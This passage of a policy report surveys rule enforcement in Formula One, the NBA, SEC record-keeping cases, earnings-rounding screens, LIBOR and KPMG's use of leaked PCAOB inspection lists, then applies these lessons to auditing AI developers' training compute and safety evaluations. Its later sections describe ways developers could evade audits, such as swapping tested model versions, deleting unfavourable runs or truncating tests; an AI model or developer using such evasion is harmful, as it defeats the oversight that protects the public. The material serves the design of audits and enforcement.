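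The results for 2025 appeared in November 2026, after a review of almost eight months. The FIA cleared nine of the 11 teams. *Williams, Alpine fall foul of F1's 2025 cost cap* (Cleeren, 2026) reports that Williams had overspent by £627,000, or 0.48 per cent. Williams had believed that the cap excluded the administrative costs of changing its company structure. The FIA accepted that the breach was unintentional and had brought no advantage, but still fined the team and cut its testing allowance by 1.5 per cent for 12 months. The FIA also fined Alpine, which had stayed under the cap but wrongly excluded costs such as marketing and bonuses.

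Red Bull's percentage cut in testing was about six times its percentage overspend, compared with about three times for Williams. Rivals can use these figures to estimate the penalty for a similar breach. They cannot include the latest fines in their estimates because the FIA did not publish the amounts, so those fines do little to warn other teams.

In Fakti's *Two teams breached Formula 1 financial rules* (2026), Williams's team principal, James Vowles, makes the more general objection that the cap could protect the leading teams, because it stops smaller ones from investing enough to catch up. The sliding scale for testing reduces this problem by giving weaker teams a larger allowance, but the basic cost cap is the same for everyone.

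### Payments outside a sports cap

A spending cap is also hard to enforce when someone else makes the payment. The National Basketball Association (NBA) limits what teams pay their players and bans teams from arranging other income for them. In September 2025, a podcast alleged that the Los Angeles Clippers had evaded this limit through Aspiration, a now-bankrupt sustainability company. The NBA hired the law firm Wachtell Lipton to investigate. The firm's *Summary Report of Independent Investigators Concerning the LA Clippers and Kawhi Leonard* (2026) found that the team had arranged endorsement deals for Leonard, one of its star players, with Aspiration and three other companies.

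In an endorsement deal, a company pays an athlete to promote it. The NBA allows such deals if the team stays out of them. If a company asks to meet a player, the team may only share contact details.

One of the four companies, Daktronics, was competing in 2020 to supply scoreboards for the Clippers' new arena. According to the investigators, the team wanted business in return, and an executive suggested that Daktronics could provide it through a deal with Leonard. The team set the price at $3 million a year for two years. When the team later decided to spend more on the scoreboard, it asked Daktronics to pay Leonard more too, and Daktronics added $2 million.

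Aspiration agreed to pay Leonard $48 million in cash and shares over four years. Its executives had opposed the deal until they heard that the Clippers would give the company more business. An early draft of a contract to offset an arena's carbon emissions set the payments to Aspiration at $7 million a year, exactly what Leonard would receive in cash. Nobody had yet meaningfully calculated the emissions.

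Each deal alone could have passed for an ordinary endorsement. When a Clippers executive introduced Leonard's uncle, who managed his business affairs, to the other three companies, she wrote in her emails that each company had asked for the introduction. The investigators found no documents to support this. They did not believe that all three had asked within six days, during the pandemic and while the season was suspended. None of the four deals was announced, and each required little of Leonard for the money. An innocent explanation was much less likely for four such deals than for one.

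The investigation took about a year and involved 73 interviews and more than 200,000 pages of documents. The NBA could require the Clippers and Leonard to cooperate, but not the companies that had paid him. The insurance broker Lockton refused, and the wireless company Boingo stopped cooperating. Aspiration's bankruptcy trustee provided records that the company might have withheld if it had still been in business.

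In September 2026 the NBA fined the Clippers $30 million and took away five first-round draft picks, which give a team an early choice of new players. It also suspended the team's owner, Steve Ballmer, for a year. The player involved, Kawhi Leonard, had to pay only $700,000 and kept his contract. CBS Sports' *Why wasn't Kawhi Leonard's contract wasn't voided?* (2026) contrasts this with a case from 2000, in which the NBA cancelled a player's contract when it had a written agreement between him and a team. The NBA had no such document linking Leonard's endorsements to his decision to play for the Clippers.

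The Clippers reject the findings, calling the investigation biased, and have promised to challenge them. The NBA and the players' union say the penalties are final, according to Heavy's *Can Clippers Appeal Kawhi Leonard Ruling?* (2026). The fine is less than half of the $66 million that the four companies agreed to pay Leonard, so much of the deterrence has to come from the lost draft picks and the suspensions. In 2015 the NBA fined the Clippers $250,000 for helping to arrange another player's endorsement, but if the investigators are right, that fine did not deter the team.

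### Applying these methods to training compute

An AI regulator could adopt Formula One's rule that restricted work must take place on declared hardware. Training a large model on undeclared computers would then be a breach, whatever purpose the developer gave for the run. The limit should also apply regardless of who does the work, so if a partner trains a model and hands it over, the computation should count towards the receiving developer's limit.

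A standard unit would be useful too. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations a second. If the regulator counted capacity, as the FIA does, the run would count as 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer used only 40 per cent of that capacity for training, the actual total would be about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. Capacity is easier to check because it depends only on the number and type of chips and how long the developer used them. The regulator would have to set a higher limit to allow for the unused capacity.

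The FIA's treatment of older engines suggests how a regulator could respond when a developer claims that part of the computation belonged to a separate project. The regulator could count all training on declared hardware towards the limit unless the developer showed that it was unrelated. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which has the records, though honest developers would have to keep more records.

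Cutting a rich developer's computation allowance might also deter it better than a fine. If the regulator deducted ten times the excess, a developer that exceeded its limit by 3 per cent would lose 30 per cent of its next allowance. But it would keep the model it had trained, just as Red Bull kept its results, and one very good model might be worth the loss. The method also requires an allowance that the regulator can reduce, which the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP does not provide, because exceeding it only triggers extra duties.

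Formula One has another advantage that is hard to reproduce in AI. The FIA knows every team in its championship because nobody can race in secret, whereas an AI developer can train a model without telling anyone and use it only inside the company. The FIA also had to review only 11 teams and five engine manufacturers for 2025, but there are few leading AI developers too, since METR lists only twelve with published safety frameworks.

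The FIA also controls who may compete, and teams that enter the championship accept its financial rules and penalties. A government can keep a model out of its market, but the developer may be able to train and sell it elsewhere. As the Clippers case showed, even an organiser that controls entry may be unable to get records from outside companies. Many AI developers rent computers from cloud providers, so a limit on training compute would need a law that also gives inspectors access to the providers' records.

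Finally, Formula One teams race their cars in public, where rivals can study them, but an AI developer's rivals usually see only a model's answers. If a model suddenly improves, the cause could be better data or software rather than extra computation. Photographs would not help inspectors much, because a rack of chips looks the same whatever it is computing. Inspectors would need usage logs from equipment that the developer could not alter.

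## Record-keeping and statistical screening in finance

Financial regulators already require firms to keep detailed logs of their staff's work, because many financial breaches consist only of words or small changes to a number. A trader may ask a colleague to adjust an estimate slightly, or an accountant may move a cost into the next quarter. Each act takes minutes and is easy to excuse. Regulators also rely on firms' own compliance offices and on statistics to find such breaches.

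### The compliance office

A bank's compliance office turns the law into internal rules and trains staff to follow them. It approves some activities in advance, such as employees' personal share purchases, and searches trades and messages for signs of misconduct. It also answers regulators' questions. Its head, the chief compliance officer, usually reports to the chief executive, the most senior lawyer or the board of directors.

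A firm's compliance office sees far more than an outside inspector, but the firm pays its staff and sets its budget. That dependence matters little when a breach hurts the firm, as when a trader hides losses. But when a breach would earn the firm $2 million, a compliance officer who stops it costs her employer and colleagues money, and they may decide her bonus.

Regulators try to reduce this conflict by involving the board. In US mutual funds, the independent directors must approve the chief compliance officer's appointment, pay and removal. In September 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a weaker safeguard for transfer agents, which record who owns a company's shares. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Modernization of Transfer Agent Rules* (2026) explains that the agents' boards would have to approve written compliance procedures at least once a year.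 Directors are less exposed to a sales team's complaints than a chief executive is, but they still answer to owners who share in the gain.

### Making a missing record an offence

A compliance office can only search messages that the firm has kept. US law therefore requires financial firms to preserve business communications for up to six years, according to Radical Compliance's *SEC Chair Talks Messaging Enforcement, Misses Point* (2025). If an employee discusses business on a private messaging app, the firm cannot store the conversation and so breaks the rule, whatever the messages say. Lawyers call such messages "off-channel".

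Suppose a broker can earn $100,000 by recommending an investment without telling clients that its promoter is paying him. If he writes about the arrangement on the firm's system, reviewers catch him one time in five, so by Becker's condition a penalty above $500,000 deters him. If he uses his own phone, they catch him one time in 50, so the penalty must exceed $5 million to deter him.

A breach of the record-keeping duty is easier to prove. A colleague's screenshot may show that the broker discussed business privately even if the incriminating messages are gone. If inspectors can prove this one time in five, a $500,000 penalty for the missing record is enough to deter him.

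A small penalty for missing records would not deter the broker from using his phone. If it were $10,000 and the penalty for the hidden payment were $500,000, his expected loss would be $100,000 if he used the firm's system but only $12,000 if he used his phone. The penalty for missing records therefore has to be close to the penalty for the offence they might have revealed. But an employee who only texted a client about the time of a meeting would then face that penalty too.

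### The SEC's off-channel cases

The SEC began a campaign against off-channel messages in December 2021, when it and the US derivatives regulator fined JPMorgan Chase $200 million and required the bank to overhaul its record-keeping and staff discipline. Choe and Patrone's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026) counts roughly 100 actions by the time the campaign ended in January 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the SEC's own figures of 95 actions against firms and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, or about $24 million per action.

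The penalties varied widely. In 2024 Raymond James agreed to pay $50 million and RBC Capital Markets $45 million, according to The Bond Buyer's *SEC's Atkins Criticizes Off-Channel Comms Enforcement* (2026). The last group of settlements ranged from $600,000 to $12 million.

The SEC's new leaders have since criticized the campaign. In its results for 2025, the agency said these cases had identified no direct harm to investors. Two of its commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already dissented from a settlement in September 2024 because they doubted that firms could realistically comply. The SEC adopted the rules decades ago, when in practice they covered only formal communications on paper. Critics complained that applying them to every text message made official records of what would once have been hallway conversations.

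The lack of proven harm is weaker evidence against the campaign than it seems, because an inspector who cannot read a message cannot show that it harmed anyone. Many of the cases would look the same whether or not the missing messages were harmful. For the same reason, the $2.3 billion in penalties does not measure the harm that the SEC prevented. The objection that firms could not comply is more serious, because a firm that expects to be in breach whatever it does has less reason to try to comply.

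*SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* (Jarvis, 2025) reports that experts think the campaign improved firms' record-keeping. That is plausible given the size of the fines, but better records do not show that staff committed fewer of the breaches that records are meant to reveal.

By 2026 the SEC had largely stopped bringing such cases. Nicodemus (2026) reports that Uyeda told investment advisers in March that the agency would no longer prioritise cases based on off-channel messages alone. In May the chairman, Paul Atkins, called the campaign an example of "exactly how regulators should not act". The SEC's civil penalties for all offences in fiscal year 2026 came to $343 million, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

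The record-keeping duty itself has not changed. The SEC refused to reopen earlier settlements, even for firms that argued their penalties were disproportionate. In January 2026 FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, fined a firm $750,000 for an off-channel violation. A firm that relaxes its compliance now may also face different SEC commissioners before the six-year retention period ends.

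A federal court tested the rule a month later in a case against Arete Wealth Management. The SEC alleged that brokers at the firm had promoted an oil and gas investment without disclosing their own compensation, and had used text messages to conceal what they were doing. The investment turned out to be a fraud. The SEC also charged the firm's former chief compliance officer. Arete argued that the record-keeping rule was too vague and that the whole industry had the same problem.

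The judge rejected both arguments. As Choe and Patrone recount, he dismissed one theory of fraud, which relied on the brokers hiding their conduct by texting, but let the record-keeping charge go ahead. He inferred that the brokers knew the firm would not keep their texts, because they knew it banned texting. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, not whether anyone had broken the law. It still shows why regulators like record-keeping offences, since the charge survived when a fraud theory based on the same texts failed.

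An AI regulator could avoid much of the argument over vagueness by listing the records it wants. It might require a developer to keep the settings and results of every safety test, and the messages in which staff decided which results to report. This would exclude most casual conversation, although staff could still discuss an unwelcome result in person and leave no record.

### Missing fours in company earnings

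When there are too many records to read, a regulator can look for patterns in the numbers. A well-known statistical screen uses earnings per share, which is a company's profit divided by its number of shares. Investors compare this figure with analysts' forecasts, and a company's share price may drop if it falls a cent short.

Companies report earnings per share to the nearest cent. As Baruch College's *Don't Fear the Four* (2023) explains, half a cent or more rounds up and anything less rounds down. A company that earned 13.4 cents per share reports 13, while one that earned 13.5 reports 14. If the company has 100 million shares, its managers need to find only $100,000 more profit to get from 13.4 to 13.5, compared with $500,000 if they start from 13.0.

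If managers make such adjustments, the digit 4 should be unusually rare in the tenths-of-a-cent place. *Quadrophobia* (Grundfest and Malenko, 2009) found that it was. One version of the study covered 951,612 quarterly reports from 25,189 companies between 1980 and 2013, according to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer.

The missing fours can arise without false accounts. Profit depends on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Managers who see 13.4 may recheck their estimates and find a defensible reason to add $100,000, but those who see 13.6 have no reason to recheck. The *Online Appendix for "Quadrophobia"* discusses three ways to raise the figure: changing estimates of income and costs that have not yet turned into cash, changing real activities, and moving items between categories in the accounts. In principle, each adjustment could pass an audit, and only repeated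 adjustments in one direction would look suspicious.

Several findings suggest that the habit is deliberate. Grundfest and Malenko found that fours became rarer when a company gained analyst coverage and more common when it lost coverage. In the published version, *Quadrophobia* (2022), fours are also rarer when executives' pay depends more on the share price and when a company expects to break the conditions of its loans. Companies with a history of missing fours were more likely to correct their accounts later, to face SEC enforcement and to be sued by investors.

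These results describe averages, and a screen based on them can easily flag an honest company. If every digit is equally likely, the chance that an honest company has no four in 40 quarters is 0.9^40, about 1.5 per cent. Among 5,000 honest companies, about 74 would look suspicious by chance.

If another 20 companies round up every four, the screen flags them along with the 74 honest ones, so a flagged company has only a 20 in 94 chance, or about 21 per cent, of being one that cheats. Using 80 quarters would cut the number of honest companies flagged to about one, but that would take 20 years of data, and few managers stay that long. The screen would also miss most companies that round up only half of their fours, because each has about an 87 per cent chance of showing at least one four in 40 quarters.

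For these reasons, a regulator can use the screen to choose whom to investigate but not to prove a breach. The SEC appears to have used it this way in 2018, when it asked at least 10 companies about accounting adjustments that might have raised their earnings per share. BloombergQuint's *Better to Round Up Than Down* (2018) reported the inquiry and linked it to the research on missing fours.

In September 2020, the SEC announced the first two settlements from its EPS Initiative (SEC, 2020). One was with Interface, which had adjusted its accounts for bonuses, consultants' fees and payments in shares. Covington's *SEC Targets Small Accounting Adjustments in First Enforcement Actions* (2020) explains that the adjustments broke accounting rules and raised earnings by 2 to 4 cents per share each quarter, enough to meet or beat analysts' forecasts. The SEC charged the company with negligent fraud,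 false reporting and poor internal controls.

The other settlement was with the bank Fulton Financial. Fulton had taken $1.3 million off the stated value of its rights to collect fees for managing mortgages. According to the SEC order, the bank kept this reduction in place for two quarters although its published valuation method did not support it. Fulton reversed the reduction in the next quarter, which added a cent to earnings per share when the bank would otherwise have missed the forecast.

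In both cases the SEC relied on specific accounting entries, not on how often a digit appeared. Interface's adjustments were also far larger than the fraction of a cent needed to round up a four, which fits the finding that companies reporting unusually few fours tend to have other accounting problems.

A similar screen for AI developers might look for too many safety scores just below a threshold, but it would have very little data. If twelve developers each released three major models a year, a regulator would have 36 releases a year to examine, while the research on earnings used almost a million quarterly reports. The regulator would need many more scores per model, or would have to use the pattern only as a reason to ask for the test logs.

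### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a benchmark interest rate used in loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, each member of a panel of large banks estimated the interest rate it would have to pay to borrow from other banks. For a panel of 16, the organisers dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the rest.

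A bank could shift the average slightly without attracting attention. If one of the middle eight lowered its estimate by 0.08 percentage points and stayed among the eight, the average fell by 0.01 percentage points. For a trader whose contracts depended on three months' interest on $10 billion, that was worth $250,000. The bank also had a strong excuse, because it was estimating the interest rate on a loan it often did not take out, and several answers could be reasonable.

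Banks misreported for two reasons. Some traders asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them so that particular contracts would be more profitable. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, some banks also submitted low figures because a high one would have suggested that other banks no longer trusted them.

In May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* compared banks' estimates of their borrowing costs with the cost of insuring their debts against default. Several banks' estimates were much lower than the insurance prices implied. The gap gave regulators a reason to investigate but proved little by itself. Banks were making few longer-term loans to each other, so there was often no actual price to check the estimates against, and the insurance market was volatile.

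The decisive evidence came from emails and chat messages. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to British and US authorities, which published exchanges in which traders asked for particular submissions and the submitters agreed. A trader at another bank offered champagne after one favourable submission. Other banks later paid larger fines. The messages survived because banks stored their staff's communications, which is the best argument for the record-keeping rules.

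Even these messages did not settle whether the estimates were false. In 2022 a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not shown that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former trader at UBS and Citigroup, because the trial judge had told the jury that an estimate influenced by the bank's trading interests could not be genuine, when the jury should have decided that question itself. The court also said there was ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted him.

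The messages were good evidence of what the traders wanted, but the original rule required only a rate at which the bank could borrow. A rule that barred submitters from considering the bank's trading positions would have made the same messages much stronger proof. Likewise, a rule for AI developers could forbid evaluation staff from considering the launch date when they choose how many attempts to run. A message with a request to consider it would then be proof of a breach.

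Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR. After a British government review in 2012, banks had to base their estimates on real transactions where possible and keep records supporting them. The organisers dropped many of the less-used versions of the rate. But banks lent to each other so rarely that their estimates still required judgement, and the last panel for the dollar rate closed in June 2023.

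LIBOR's main replacement in the United States is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt, which typically total more than a trillion dollars a day. Because the rate does not rely on banks' estimates, moving it would require a very large volume of real lending. But these one-night loans are almost free of risk, so the rate does not track banks' own borrowing costs as LIBOR was supposed to. Regulators accepted a less relevant measure because it was much harder to manipulate.

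### How KPMG obtained the inspection list

Records are much less useful if a firm learns which ones an inspector will read while it can still change them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of each large accounting firm's audits, the checks that accountants make on companies' financial statements. It keeps the sample secret until it notifies the firm, but KPMG learned which of its audits would be inspected while it could still change the records.

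The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, or 46 per cent, up from 34 per cent the year before. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on its inspections. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted, Sweet copied the PCAOB's confidential list of inspections for 2015 before he left. He testified that a senior partner told him in his first week at KPMG to "remember where [your] paycheck came from".

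The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked the files for all but two of the audits. The next year's list arrived earlier. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB employee angry at missing a promotion, phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients that the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG had already signed off these audits, but at the time auditors had 45 days after signing to assemble their final files.

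KPMG staff used that time to review and revise the files of seven banks on the list. To hide the reason, a partner told colleagues that they were doing routine work on all 35 banks in an internal monitoring programme. The inspectors then found nothing wrong with how KPMG had checked the banks' allowances for bad loans, which had been a frequent weakness. They marked two of the audits as examples of unusually good work.

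After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected the audits of ten other banks, and six had deficiencies in that same area. If the seven revised audits had been deficient at the same 60 per cent rate, all seven would have passed about once in 600 times. One of the partners had worried that KPMG would struggle to explain a return to its old results after such a large improvement.

In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 audits. This time the audits were still under way, which gave KPMG more room to improve them. But one partner became suspicious when Sweet warned her that an inspection was coming. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB.

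The people who ran the scheme worked in the office responsible for the quality of KPMG's audits. Their job was to find and correct bad work, but the firm had made better inspection results a priority, and the leaked list was a quicker way to get them. If a firm judges its compliance office by inspection results, that office faces the same temptation to cheat.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for illicitly using PCAOB data and for cheating in its internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Some staff had lowered the pass mark by editing a number in the exam's web address, and passed with less than 25 per cent of the answers correct. KPMG also had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. The PCAOB (2022) later fined KPMG's former vice chair of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people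 who used the PCAOB data.

The criminal cases failed. Prosecutors had treated the list as stolen property, but an appeals court ruled in another case that such confidential regulatory information was not property under the fraud law. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the government then conceded it had not proved its case. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that a judge also threw out the convictions of three people who had pleaded guilty. An enforcement body that depends on secret inspections therefore needs a law that specifically bans leaking or using the list.

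Secrecy also depended on every employee with access to the list, and one disappointed employee leaked it. The regulator would have been safer drawing up the list after KPMG could no longer edit its files. KPMG has since cut the time for finalising its audit files from 45 days to two business days. An AI regulator could require developers to seal their evaluation records on the day they release a model, and draw its sample of releases to inspect only after that.

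Choosing audits late would have only partly solved the problem, because Sweet also took the PCAOB's criteria for selecting them. KPMG had an outside consultant trying to predict the next year's inspections, and its partners told Sweet to share what he knew. A firm that knows the criteria can prepare the audits likely to be inspected before any list exists, but it cannot do this for audits that the regulator picks at random.

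## Auditing whether AI evaluations followed the rules

Auditing randomly chosen releases deters developers from breaking the rules only if an auditor can tell from their files whether they tested a model as required. An adherence audit checks whether a developer followed the agreed procedure, whereas a model evaluation measures what the model can do. A developer may run every required test correctly and discover that its model can help an amateur build a weapon, or skip half the tests on a model that turns out to be harmless. An evaluation of the harmless model would find nothing wrong, but the developer has still broken the rule, and its next model may be dangerous.

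*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* distinguishes adherence to a safety framework from the framework's adequacy, meaning whether it is good enough to control the risks, since a developer can fully follow a weak framework.

### One audit, step by step

Suppose a developer has registered a plan of 20 tests. It must run each test 50 times on the version it releases and report all the results. An auditor arrives a month after the release.

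Before opening any files, the auditor writes down how it reads the rule, including whether an attempt that crashes counts as one of the 50 and whether the "released version" includes the filters that block dangerous requests. It then asks the developer for objections. This step can reveal that the developer's instructions to staff never matched the rule, for example because they asked for tests of a "near-final" version. The developer can still claim that it misread the rule in good faith, but it can no longer invent a new reading to fit what the auditor finds later.

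The auditor then compares the hash of the file the testers used with the hash of the file used to serve customers. A mismatch shows that the version was swapped, though the developer can still say the change was immaterial. Even if the hashes match, the same file can behave differently with different filters, different standing instructions or more time to reason, so the auditor has to check those settings too.

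The auditor should get the run logs from the machines that ran the tests, not from the evaluation team's summary, and can compare them with the records of the system that assigns computers to jobs. If the logs show 1,000 attempts but the records show enough computer time for 1,300, someone may have deleted unwelcome runs. The developer can reply that the other 300 were trial runs to get the software working.

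Next, the auditor compares the completed tests with the plan. Suppose the developer ran 18 tests in full, stopped one after ten attempts and left one out. The comparison would reveal reduced effort and possibly selective reporting. The developer may say that the missing test was faulty. The auditor can then check when it was dropped, because an engineer who dropped it before seeing any results had less reason to cheat than one who dropped it the day after a bad score.

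The auditor also reruns a sample of the tests. On one dangerous task, the developer reported no successes in 50 attempts, but the auditor gets six in 50. If both had tested the same model in the same way, all six successes would come from the auditor's attempts only about 1.3 per cent of the time. The developer may have prompted the model poorly or reported a false score. It can still say that the auditor used better prompts or that the result was a fluke, and a fluke becomes more likely the more tests the auditor reruns.

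Interviews can reveal things nobody logged, such as a manager telling the team to stop after ten attempts, though the manager may call this a misunderstanding. Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or will profit from the model's release, so *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* suggests private interviews and anonymous surveys.

Finally, the auditor reports any departures from the rule, the developer's explanations for them, and anything the auditor could not determine. If every departure made the model look safer, the report shows a pattern that no single step would have revealed. The developer can still argue that the departures were immaterial or coincidental, and the enforcement body has to decide whether to believe it.

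### Testing one version and releasing another

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is a well-known case of a developer advertising a score from one version of a model and releasing another. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for its Llama 4 Maverick model, enough for second place on the site. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which Meta's announcement mentioned only briefly. LMArena responded that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its policy. It ranked the released version 32nd.

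Meta broke no law, and the votes measured how much people liked the answers, not how safe the model was. But Meta could point out that it had labelled the score accurately and that the site's rules had not clearly forbidden the practice, and a developer that swapped versions in a safety test could defend itself the same way. LMArena could measure the difference only because Meta had published the released model's files. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times after leaving the company that the team had used different versions for different benchmarks to get better results.

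An allegation against Google is harder to check. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written on behalf of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied. It later said it had also run further evaluations.

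A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. The jump in the score makes this plausible, but a developer can also raise a score by giving the same model more time to reason. An auditor with access to the hashes could quickly check which model Deep Think used.

### What evidence a reviewer would use

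*Third-Party Compliance Reviews* sorts the evidence a reviewer might use into four groups. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include internal reports and approval emails. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs, show how people work in practice. Technical sources include test results, system logs and the model itself.

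The paper proposes three review packages, from minimal to comprehensive. In the minimal package, a large accounting firm uses only structural sources, and the developer announces that a review took place. In the comprehensive package, accountants and AI specialists use all four kinds of evidence every 12 months, and the developer publishes a summary and delays some releases or development work until it complies in key areas. The minimal review is cheap and leaks little information, but structural sources such as organisation charts cannot show whether someone tested the wrong checkpoint.

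The reviewer also has to turn vague promises into something it can check. One method breaks each promise into controls that the company either has or lacks. For example, if a developer promises to keep its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough to use) accurate after release, the controls might include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the threats every quarter. Another method grades each process on a five-level scale from "reactive" to "optimized". Controls are better suited to breaches that a company could deny, because an auditor can prove whether staff compared two hashes, while a company can dispute which grade it deserves. However, a developer can satisfy a control that requires meetings without learning anything from them.

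### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs below are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Mostly information from the developer | Properties of one system that ordinary tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
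| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Non-public records and the auditors' own tests | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; departures from policy | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Continuous, over several years; several million dollars a year | All of the company's activities, including the inside of its models | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties |
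| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As for AAL-3, plus records secured by hardware and cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think AAL-3 would be very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible.

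The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for minor, deniable breaches. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the developer's word, so a developer that tested the wrong checkpoint could pass by claiming it tested the right one. At AAL-2, auditors confirm that the model they examine is the one in use, and they can repeat the developer's tests, but they still assume the developer is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 audit should catch a careless developer but may miss one that deletes unfavorable runs and gives a consistent account.

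An audit can also go out of date within weeks, because developers keep updating their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state which version and settings each conclusion covers, and they want conclusions to expire after a material change. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on a threshold for what counts as material.

### Secrecy, cost and scarce auditors

Developers have good reason to limit an auditor's access, because a stolen copy of a model could give a rival or a hostile government the results of years of work. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The paper recommends supervised reading rooms, separate access rights for each reviewer and a record of every file they open. Technical solutions are less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security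 Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse auditors access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. A developer that withheld its logs without such justification could then not receive a clean report.

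The cost looks manageable for the largest developers. Using the earlier estimate of 36 major releases a year, an AAL-2 audit of every release would cost at least $36 million a year, and auditing a random quarter of them would cost at least $9 million. If each audit had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a swapped version, auditing a quarter of releases would give a 20 per cent chance of detection overall, so a loss above $10 million would deter a breach worth $2 million. Smaller companies would find it harder to pay, because some of the cost is fixed however narrow the review is.

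Finding enough auditors may be harder. If an audit takes one team four months, nine audits a year need three teams and 36 need twelve. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* rates the large accounting firms high on compliance experience but low on AI expertise, and rates organisations such as METR and Apollo Research the other way round. It therefore suggests combining the two. However, an organisation that already sells evaluations to a developer has a reason not to upset that developer.

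### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, the economists who studied extra inspections of polluting plants in Gujarat, also tested whether auditors report more honestly when the company they audit doesn't hire them, and published the results in 2013. Plants in Gujarat had to commission yearly environmental audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves.

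The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers also repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 per cent did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mainly because the dirtiest ones improved.

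The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Becker's condition suggests why they might work together. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million from a developer and expects to lose the contract if it reports a breach. A second team repeats one audit in five and recognises a false clean report 80 per cent of the time, so the chance of exposure is 16 per cent. Exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $6.25 million to deter it from filing a false report. If a central body assigns the auditor and pays the same fee whatever it reports, the auditor gains little by hiding a breach, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

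Proposals for AI audits copy this design only in part. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* covers voluntary reviews, in which the developer chooses its reviewer, but it advises against hiring one that also sells the developer other services. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, funding for the audit must come from someone other than the developer, and an oversight body can inspect the audit itself. Central payment and something like back-checks are therefore required only at a level that is still very difficult to reach. None of the four levels requires random assignment.

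All three could start earlier. Even if only three firms were qualified, choosing one at random would stop a developer from picking the most lenient. Back-checks may be easier than in Gujarat, because a second team can test the same stored checkpoint, while a chimney's emissions vary from day to day. But Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against fixed limits, whereas an AI auditor often has to decide first what a developer's promise meant.

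### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree about what such a promise means. The promise is binding under SB 53, the California law that makes developers follow their own safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

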